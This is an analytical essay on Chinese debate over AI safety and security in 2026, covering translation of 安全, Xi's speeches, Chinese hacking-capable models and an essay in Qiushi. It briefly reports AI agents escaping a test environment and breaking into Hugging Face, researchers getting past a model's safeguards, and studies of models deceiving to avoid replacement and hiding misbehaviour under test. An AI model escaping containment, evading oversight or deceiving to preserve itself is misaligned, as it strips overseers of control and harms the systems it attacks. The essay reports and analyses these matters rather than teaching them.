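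Chinese editors also removed material from what they published. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thinks editors mostly made such cuts on their own initiative. Some of the readers who sympathized with Amodei had therefore seen a milder version of his views, though many Chinese users knew his views well enough to call Claude "anti-China AI" (反华AI). By September ChinaTalk was reporting open hostility to Anthropic.

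### On the agenda, but undecided

Chinese officials' views were harder to find out. ChinaTalk asked Matt Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz about them in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began their May summit. Gewirtz, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, recalled that Beijing at first gave Biden's proposals for AI safety talks a "cold shoulder", then agreed once it saw little to lose. Trump's officials later mocked the subject until Mythos changed their minds.

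Sheehan described how the Chinese side had changed by comparing two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out AI risks and countermeasures. Bodies under the CAC, China's internet regulator, issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. He called the first version very general and light on what Americans mean by AI safety. It mentioned jobs only vaguely, while the second warned, in his paraphrase, that AI would devalue labour relative to capital and disrupt society. The second version also gave more prominence to misuse and loss of control.

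According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the 2024 text already listed these risks: job losses, help with nuclear or biochemical weapons, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The larger change is that version 2.0 sets out more than 30 practical measures for the stages of a system's life, such as a way to roll the system back during development and security checks on outside tools before deployment. It also includes kill switches. Neither version is binding law.

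When Sheehan asked people involved in the revision what the new safety passages meant, they told him in September 2025 that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. China then set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety and security under Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Sheehan considers one of the country's more safety-minded institutions. After Mythos, some of Sheehan's contacts said officials regarded it as one more hacking tool, while others said officials seemed shaken. Sheehan made clear that these accounts were second-hand, and the officials may have disagreed with one another.

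Sheehan proposed that what comes next might follow a sequence, "control, harness, govern", based on China's handling of the internet. The Party first controls what a technology lets people say. For the internet, this phase lasted from about 2012 to 2014 and included a 2013 crackdown on influential bloggers. The Party then harnesses the technology for the economy, as it did with the "Internet Plus" campaign from 2014 or 2015. Finally, it governs the social effects, which for the internet meant laws on cybersecurity and personal data and, later, the crackdown on technology companies.

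Sheehan dated the control phase for AI to 2021–2023, when the CAC wrote its first AI rules. The "AI+" programme is the harnessing phase. The governing phase was just beginning, with rules on AI that imitates people, finalised in April 2026, that address addiction and harm to minors. The phases overlap more than this suggests, since the 2021 algorithm rules already protected delivery riders. Gewirtz added that Beijing was also stopping AI companies from buying the foreign chips they wanted, a form of control that internet companies never faced.

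### Testing, and the missing terrorists

Sheehan expected little from the summit, and certainly no deal in which each side would hold back if the other did. He wanted working-level talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities. American companies had faced few legal requirements and had focused on voluntary tests for extreme risks. Chinese companies did far less of this testing because they spent their time on compulsory tests, mostly of political content. Better Chinese testing would benefit Americans too, because criminals anywhere could use a dangerous Chinese model. Knowing how to test for an ability can help a lab build it, but Sheehan thought the two sides could still share fairly general information about methods.

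Americans often illustrate AI risk with a terrorist making a bioweapon, but Chinese specialists have been more sceptical of that example. Sheehan suggested, in an explanation he called "half-baked", that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them first, while the Party thinks of terrorists as domestic and from one ethnic group, so it worries less about foreign groups armed with AI.

Schneider and Gewirtz both called this a bad take. Schneider pointed out that, by some accounts, fear of extremist influence from abroad had set off the repression in Xinjiang. Gewirtz said he could think of no government that plans so obsessively for catastrophe. He thought Beijing's calm more likely came from doubt that AI adds much to existing weapons, and that this doubt might not last. Sheehan replied that the Party's paranoia is directed at the United States, not at terrorists. Gewirtz then suggested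 testing the explanation on Japan, which has suffered a nerve gas attack. If experience of terrorism explains the difference, Japan should worry about AI weapons more than other countries do, but nobody had the data. Schneider also noted that people in China cannot discuss terrorism freely in public, so its absence from published Chinese texts is poor evidence that officials are unconcerned. The Framework's mention of biochemical weapons suggests that officials had at least noticed the risk.

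### Release, restrict or nationalise

In July ChinaTalk published an episode and an article, both titled *China's Mythos Moment*, about what Beijing would do when a Chinese company had its own Mythos. The episode brought together Sheehan and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, shortly before Xi spoke in Shanghai. The article came out after the speech and described three possible futures for GLM 6, a fictional Zhipu model.

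In the first scenario, Zhipu publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, with hardly any official intervention. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the scenario, noted that regulators did not appear to test for hacking ability and that strong Chinese models had recently come out without fuss. Beijing would gain customers and prestige abroad. In the scenario, cyberattacks follow, and the government begins to check each new model's hacking ability before release.

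The second scenario is a state-led Glasswing. Ministries and state companies would get the model first and repair their systems, trusted private companies would follow, and the public would eventually receive a weakened version. This would protect the country while still putting the model to use. Lily Ottinger, who described this scenario, expected delays because no official would want to be responsible for what happened after release.

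In the third, the security services keep the full model for the state and partly absorb the company. Irene Zhang defended this possibility by citing China's history of secret weapons programmes and official language about preventing risks before they spread. The main objection is that state control might ruin the private sector that built these models.

| | Release | State-led Glasswing | Nationalisation |
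|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The four gave these odds for a Mythos-level model. The outcome Zhang thinks most likely is the hardest to check because, as the article concedes, the public would not find out about it.

Much depends on whether the government would learn of a model's hacking ability in time. Sheehan said that the tests companies must submit to the CAC did not cover hacking, but that the CAC talks to companies constantly and that surprising it would be "self-destructive". He expected it to add hacking tests to the existing procedure. After a sudden jump in ability, he expected it to give access to the government first, then companies, then everyone. Ottinger was less confident because researchers she had met in China planned to make their models no safer than the law required.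 Xu agreed that China would probably delay the release of such a model. Anthropic had started Glasswing and chosen its members, but he said a government agency would do both in China.

The three disagreed most about open weights. Reuters had reported on 7 July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Sheehan recalled that they were from the commerce ministry and the planning agency, not the CAC, and suspected that they wanted a veto over exports. He doubted that Beijing would restrict openness broadly, because it gains so much from presenting itself as the country that shares. Schneider thought this would change as soon as someone used a Chinese model to steal and publish the Party's secrets. Xu answered that the largest models need so much hardware that governments could simply police the few companies able to run them. Sheehan was unconvinced because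 North Korea or a rich criminal group could get the hardware, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own machines.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi addressed the World AI Conference on 17 July, a day after Moonshot AI launched its powerful Kimi K3. He called for openness and open source, and said China must guard against AI's risks and "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) of AI specifically. She cautioned that this did not show he shared Western researchers' fear of superintelligence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

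Xi's phrase 内生和衍生风险 is another example of the translation problem. ChinaTalk's version has "endogenous and derivative risks", while DigiChina's contributors have "inherent and secondary". Geopolitechs lists "inherent" and "derivative" risks among the Framework's three categories, so Xi was probably using the regulators' vocabulary. Readers of either translation could easily miss the connection.

ChinaTalk's staff debated the speech in *Kimi and Xi*. Schneider compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos address, which promised open trade shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea. Zakaria thought Xi saw no conflict between openness and safety because Xi regarded AI as a normal technology that, like the internet, needs only good cybersecurity. Ottinger thought the speech reassured Chinese researchers that no crackdown was coming, while Zakaria also heard a warning to companies thinking of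 closing their models.

Zhang traced Xi's closing quotation to the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, a record of a debate in 81 BC, and saw a parallel with AI. In both cases, she thought, private firms largely ran the industry and the state was deciding how much to take from them. She asked experts to correct her, and the history does need correcting, since the Han state had taken over salt and iron decades before the debate, which was about whether to give them up. Graham Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) takes Xi's words at face value. On his reading, Xi put openness first among four points and control second, as Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

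### The forecasts against events

ChinaTalk quoted two forecasts of when China would match Mythos. It reported that Zhipu's Tang Jie had said this would happen before the end of 2026, but Tang's actual words were vaguer. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, Elon Musk had guessed "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027, and Tang replied, "Won't take that long." The other forecast, February 2027, came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, which would point to November 2026.

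In early summer, Chinese models still trailed the best American ones in hacking ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, rated the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

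On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had reason to stress the danger of a free rival, but it also had little to gain from admitting that its lead had gone. Tang was right, at least about hacking, and IAPS's date was about six months too late. Founder Park had also been too pessimistic about open labs, although American companies had kept selling strong models, which was the one condition under which its author had hoped to be wrong.

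The release was closest to Zakaria's scenario, but it followed a small, private version of Glasswing. Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and Zhipu then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Contrary to Xu's prediction, the company announced all this itself, though the CAC may have had a say in private. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's weak safeguards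 between 64% and 100% of the time.

GLM-5.3 also weakens Xu's argument about hardware. It has 320 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so many more people can afford to run it.

Controls then tightened, as they do at the end of Zakaria's story. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on generating malicious code and limits on tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Sheehan had guessed in July that the commerce ministry was preparing such controls. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring a second approval before anyone may download the weights of a model it has approved for its own online service. DeepSeek will compare each candidate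 with the strongest open model available and with the leading closed models.

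## September to December 2026: the dispute over what AI safety means

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Both accounts also came out in Chinese. In early September Irene Zhang surveyed the Chinese coverage for ChinaTalk. Her article ends with a state media essay on who gets to decide what counts as AI 安全, a term that can mean either safety or security. Chinese engineers, officials and Party writers were still arguing over that question in November.

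### An American accident in the Chinese press

The most sober report Zhang translated appeared on 29 August in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. Its reporters relied on the published investigations and Western news stories. They stressed that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and asked how people could detect such behaviour in time and stop several agents from making it worse together, but they proposed no policy. ChinaTalk inferred from the article that the ministry saw the threat but that China's leaders might not yet consider it urgent. That is a lot to infer from a news report, since reporters retelling a foreign investigation have little reason to add Chinese policy proposals.

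Xinhua, the state news agency, took a patriotic line and wrote that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 had "saved the day" (救场). State-led accounts on the microblogging site Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". Zhang doubted that Beijing had ordered any of this, because Chinese editors know that nationalism attracts readers. The professor Xinhua quoted, Zhang Yue of Shandong University, was more careful than the agency. He valued open models for the variety they bring, but thought the critical question was whether people could adequately understand, verify and supervise increasingly autonomous systems.

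The story of the rescue was also largely wrong. Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards reacted to the details of the attack and made them useless for the job. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to go through the logs. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the model had helped to contain the attack "very quickly". But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had read both investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk agreed with Patel and concluded that GLM-5.2 had mostly helped to work out afterwards what had happened. Jernite was closer to the events, but his company's business depends on open models. On either account, GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filters, which is an advantage of open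 models from any country.

Two security specialists drew practical lessons. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, told *Science and Technology Daily* that defenders would have to use AI against AI, with detection and isolation at machine speed, and should treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 worried most about the agents' persistence. He wrote that a human hacker gives up after a few hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so AI has changed the cost of an attack as well as the skill behind it. He wanted firm limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and more rigorous disclosure of AI incidents.

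Zhou also rejected the patriotic reading. He said the lesson for China was that banks and hospitals need models they can run and control themselves, "not simply that domestic models beat American ones". He sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in his further advice that companies will need a dedicated security agent to watch over their other agents. Most of his other points match those of Huang, who has no product to sell.

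Zhang placed China in an "ambiguous phase", in which Beijing knew that such attacks would eventually reach it but felt no urgency. She cited Kyle Chan's comparison with climate policy a decade earlier. Chan expected China to take meaningful action on AI safety only once it saw the problem as domestic.

### One essay, two translations

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long essay on Anthropic and American AI politics. The channel specialises in relations with the United States, and ChinaTalk treats it as an authoritative guide to Beijing's views.

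The essay traces Anthropic to a saviour complex in its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shaped by effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It argues that Anthropic wants to build superintelligence and put it in the hands of people it considers morally superior, has repeatedly overstepped the normal limits of corporate behaviour to do so, and has ended up as a tool in Washington's AI arms race. The essay quotes Amodei's writing alongside *The Technological Republic*, a book associated with Alex Karp of the military software company Palantir. It argues that both men combine a belief in AGI with talk of democracy to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley. The essay calls this "American disease" (美国病) and says its worst symptom is a complete absence of self-doubt.

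Near the end, the author argues that people must first separate genuine threats to 安全 from mere technological competition. The author writes that the United States has labelled Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open, and that Anthropic presents commercial competition as a matter of 安全 when it treats users in different regions differently. In the author's view, if an American company writes the definition, its competitors will always count as threats. The author therefore wants "a scientific definition that both sides can accept".

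In Sinocism, Bill Bishop translated 安全 in these paragraphs as "security". Zhang changed the word to "safety", and said so in a note.

If the word is translated as "security", the passage makes a familiar trade complaint that Washington, with Anthropic's help, calls Chinese products a danger to the nation in order to keep them out. The two governments would then have to agree on which products really endanger a state, a question for diplomats and trade officials. If it is translated as "safety", the passage becomes part of the argument over how dangerous AI itself is and who may judge that, and its demand extends to the tests and risk thresholds that Anthropic and other laboratories write for themselves. Zhang concluded that Beijing would reject a definition of AI safety borrowed wholly from Western thinkers and would set out its own in the coming months and years. Her conclusion follows fairly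 naturally from the "safety" translation, but a reader who saw only "security" would be unlikely to reach it.

ChinaTalk prefers "safety" because it matches the word "unsafe" later in the passage and because the author meant to address the Western debate on AI safety. The first reason is weak, because "unsafe" is itself a translation, presumably of 不安全, and a translator who had chosen "security" could have written "insecure". The second is better, since the essay is about a company best known for talking about safety. But American officials who object to Chinese models mostly speak of national security, so Bishop's "security" suits the sentence about the United States at least as well. The author most likely meant both. A Chinese writer can shift from one sense to the other without changing the word, and this author accuses Anthropic of making the same shift, from danger to rivalry. A reply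 below the article promises a reader an edit but doesn't identify the passage.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark once wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a remark that the China Media Project quoted as an example of imagined convergence between Chinese and American views. The Yuyuan Tantian passage partly supports both sides, because it accepts that there are genuine threats but disputes Anthropic's right to say which they are.

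### The engineer who compared Anthropic to Hitler

Chinese criticism of Anthropic became much harsher in mid-September. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development and for measures against China that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The next day Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a post on his personal blog that went viral. Zhang made it the centre of *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), which ChinaTalk published on 18 September.

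Liu writes kernels, the small, carefully tuned programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. He loves the work and expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. After that, he hopes to stay employed as a "mecha pilot" (机甲驾驶员), steering AI agents. He reasons that refusing to help would change nothing, because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

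Liu sees two possible futures. One is communism, in which AI makes everyone much better off, but he stops describing it because he is worried about the censors. The other is the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority and everyone else gets a weak version. Liu thinks the way to avoid the second is to give everyone the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He writes that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

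Zhang reports that readers on the blog, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supported Liu. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. She also reports sympathetic coverage in the business outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai, although her link for 36Kr leads to a 2015 research paper. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

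From this Zhang draws a large conclusion. The Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to think that nothing but anti-Chinese ideology drives it. Chinese technologists grew up in an international profession, she argues, and assumed that their American colleagues shared their mixture of idealism and business sense. They are now discovering that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. She thinks political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They study balance sheets and opinion polls, look for a coordinated plot against China, and miss how sincerely many Americans hold their views. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang had explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance with a long career around AI: AI will bring enormous power, democracies should have it first, and so the United States should restrict exports to China. He found this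 almost too simple to believe. (Anthropic's past grant to ChinaTalk is worth remembering when Zhang presents Amodei as sincere.)

Her point about the analysts fits some of the evidence. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang attributed Amodei's proposals to business interests and called them contradictory, because Amodei admitted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Her point doesn't fit the Yuyuan Tantian essay, whose influential Beijing author insisted that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and found that conviction more frightening than greed.

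Liu's post also doesn't fully support Zhang's thesis. In the passages she translates, he never calls talk of AI danger a pretext. He fears for his own work, feels trapped in a race that nobody can leave on their own, and worries that a few companies will control the strongest systems. Many Americans who work on AI safety share these fears. Liu does disagree with Anthropic about who should hold the technology, but the harsher judgement of American motives comes mostly from his commenters and from Zhang's own reading of the mood.

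It is hard to tell how well the commenters represent Chinese technologists. Posts go viral because they are unusual, and most people who comment on them already have strong feelings. Anyone can write on Zhihu or Xiaohongshu, and Zhang gives no count of comments and no indication of how many commenters work in AI or have ever met an American researcher. Censorship distorts the picture further, because it is safe to praise a Chinese company and insult an American one, while Liu didn't dare to finish a paragraph about communism. Still, he signed his name, his employer let the post stand and a state-owned outlet covered it sympathetically, so his opinion was at least respectable. The post and its reception are good evidence that some Chinese engineers were furious with Anthropic that week, but they give little indication of how many.

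The anger was also older than the word "radicalizes" suggests. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, in an earlier issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI, had presented an essay from *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasted DeepSeek with an AI industry under American monopolies. ChinAI's editor thought some of the essay's comparisons were too crude, but noted that the magazine was influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals. In June, after Anthropic urged Washington to do more to slow China's AI, reporters at Science and Technology Daily attacked the company in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The same newspaper covered the Hugging Face incident neutrally in August.

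### Fear of AI without fear of Anthropic

The *Global Times* also distinguished between the danger and the policy. Two days before Amodei's essay, it relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, in a report that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Its attack four days later targeted Amodei's measures against China.

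Writers with no connection to Anthropic also made the case to Chinese readers for worrying about AI. In January the scientist Zeng Yi told the *People's Daily* that the central risks of superintelligence were a failure to align it with human values and a loss of control over it. He warned that its abilities could magnify even a small error in its goals into a catastrophe. He cited research in which language models used deception to avoid being replaced, and hid misbehaviour when they recognised a test. In August 余华莘, a columnist for Sina Finance, explained existential risk in plain language, drawing on work from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where effective altruists developed the idea. An earlier study of 61 mainland sources had also found Western warnings presented as urgent and credible. This doesn't disprove Zhang's account of angry engineers, but it shows that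 the engineers were only one part of the Chinese debate.

Chinese officials rejected the American idea of a slowdown but acknowledged some of the dangers that prompted it. The foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter article for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. But on a visit to Washington later that month, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". According to the White House, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, and Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

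Outside observers differed on what worried Beijing most. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart, citing a 13 September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) stressed that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described. The two accounts are compatible, since China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both misuse and loss of control.

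By late October a Chinese news site had even published a call to slow the race. The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) is an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, who was attending a governance forum in Xiong'an. Miailhe said that leading scientists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, while aviation and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1%. He wanted China and the United States to agree on what neither should do, starting with loss of control and criminal misuse, and to begin by monitoring incidents together. He added that China had released version 3.0 of its framework in September, which names both risks. His slowdown would bind both countries and was not meant to lengthen America's lead, a difference from Amodei that matters to Chinese editors.

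### Human survival in *Qiushi*

On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan (青原). Its first part lists dangers that cross borders: criminals had faked recordings of politicians and used AI to attack city water and power systems, and military algorithms might turn a misjudgement into a war. Qing Yuan then writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

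According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some people, jacquesthibs added, may read it as the journal's own opinion and not as a change of policy. Whether Sheehan is right depends on what counts as authoritative. Zeng's warning was nearly as stark and had appeared ten months earlier in the *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, but Zeng was a scientist speaking for himself in an interview. Qing Yuan was writing in the Party's theory journal and building on Xi's July speech in Shanghai. Xi had spoken there of loss of control, and the essay goes further by raising human survival.

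The sentence contains two translation problems. One is the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The Sina columnist, explaining the Western theory of self-improving AI, used the more literal 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the ordinary word for a bomb going off. Qing Yuan may therefore have meant only a period of very rapid progress, though the warning about goals and survival holds under either reading.

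The other problem is again 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security". The original calls the threat to human survival a "major 安全 risk". Here the word means "safety", because the threat is a machine pursuing its own goals, which English-speaking researchers call a safety problem. Later in the essay, Qing Yuan urges countries to oppose stretching 国家安全, which can only mean "national security", to cover AI. This is the same complaint as in the Yuyuan Tantian essay, but Qing Yuan keeps the two meanings apart. Qing Yuan accepts that the danger, which Western researchers did the most to describe, is real, but rejects it as a reason for Washington's export controls.

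The warning takes up one sentence of the long *Qiushi* essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan calls for red lines, early warning systems and AI that always remains under human control, but not for slower development. Because rival blocs cannot soon agree on everything, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate alerts, public health and disaster relief, though cooperation on these would do little about a model that its developers no longer control.

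*Qiushi*'s editors stood by the sentence. On 27 November they republished most of the first part on the journal's website under a new title. They kept the warning about human survival unchanged and left out the passage on export controls.
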